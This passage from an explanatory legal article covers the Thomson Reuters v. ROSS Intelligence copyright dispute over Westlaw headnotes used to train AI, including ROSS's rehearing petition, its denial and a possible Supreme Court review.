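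Language models have since made that work much cheaper, because a developer can give a model an opinion and ask for questions about it. The ruling does not prevent this, but a model trained on Westlaw's headnotes might repeat their wording, and its developer could then face much the same claim as ROSS.

A rival would also want proof of where its wording came from. Frankfurt Kurnit's *Court rules that developers use of copyrighted material to train AI* quotes Bibas's remark that a memo resembling a headnote more than the opinion was "strong circumstantial evidence of actual copying." A rival could reduce the risk of that inference by keeping its writers off Westlaw and saving their drafts with a note of the passages they used.

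The judgment against ROSS rested on the wording of individual headnotes, so it does not settle how far a rival may use headnotes to find passages in opinions. A lawyer who reads a headnote, clicks through to the opinion and writes a fresh summary has taken an idea, which copyright allows. But a company that did this for every headnote under every topic might be copying West's selection of points, even if it never repeated a phrase.

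Contracts can restrict a rival too. A subscriber may have promised not to use Westlaw to build a competing product, and could be sued for breaking that promise even if the copied text has no copyright. Thomson Reuters has also made a claim for interference with contract, so it does not depend on copyright alone.

### The request for a rehearing

On October 7, ROSS told the Third Circuit that it would seek a rehearing en banc, in which the full court would hear the appeal again. PayAuthors' *ROSS Intelligence tells the Third Circuit it will petition for rehearing* (2026) reports that ROSS asked to move the deadline from October 13 to November 3, citing complex copyright issues and the lack of any earlier appellate ruling on AI training and fair use. Thomson Reuters did not object, and the clerk granted the extension, according to PayAuthors' *Third Circuit gives ROSS Intelligence until Nov.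 3 to seek rehearing* (2026).

Law360 reported on the petition on November 5. ROSS complained that the panel had asked the wrong question "at every turn," which was broad enough to cover originality as well as fair use.

Ross had contested the headnotes' originality since at least April 2025, when it first asked the Third Circuit to take the appeal. Bloomberg Law's *Ross Urges Review of Key AI Copyright Questions in Westlaw Case* (2025) quotes its argument that "industry conventions and functionality dictate" what headnote editors do. Convention may well explain why headnotes are short and cover one point each, but not their exact wording, which differs between West and Lexis.

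Faisal reports that the Third Circuit denied the rehearing petition on December 2. The denial leaves the panel's opinion in place, but it does not mean the full court agreed with all of the reasoning. Appeals courts rehear few cases, and judges may vote against rehearing because they think an issue is too narrow or better left for another case.

ROSS's lawyer, Yaira Dubin, said the ruling exposes AI developers to severe liability and that the company would ask the Supreme Court to review it. ROSS has 90 days from the denial to file, until March 2, 2027, unless a justice grants an extension. The Supreme Court accepts only a small fraction of such requests.

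The justices could also agree to hear only part of the case. If they took up fair use alone and ruled for ROSS, the Third Circuit's decision that the headnotes are original would still stand. Other AI developers might then be free to train on headnotes, but a publisher that reprinted West's headnotes in a competing set of case reports would need a different defense. If the justices instead held that the headnotes were not original, ROSS would not need fair use for the 2,243 headnotes.
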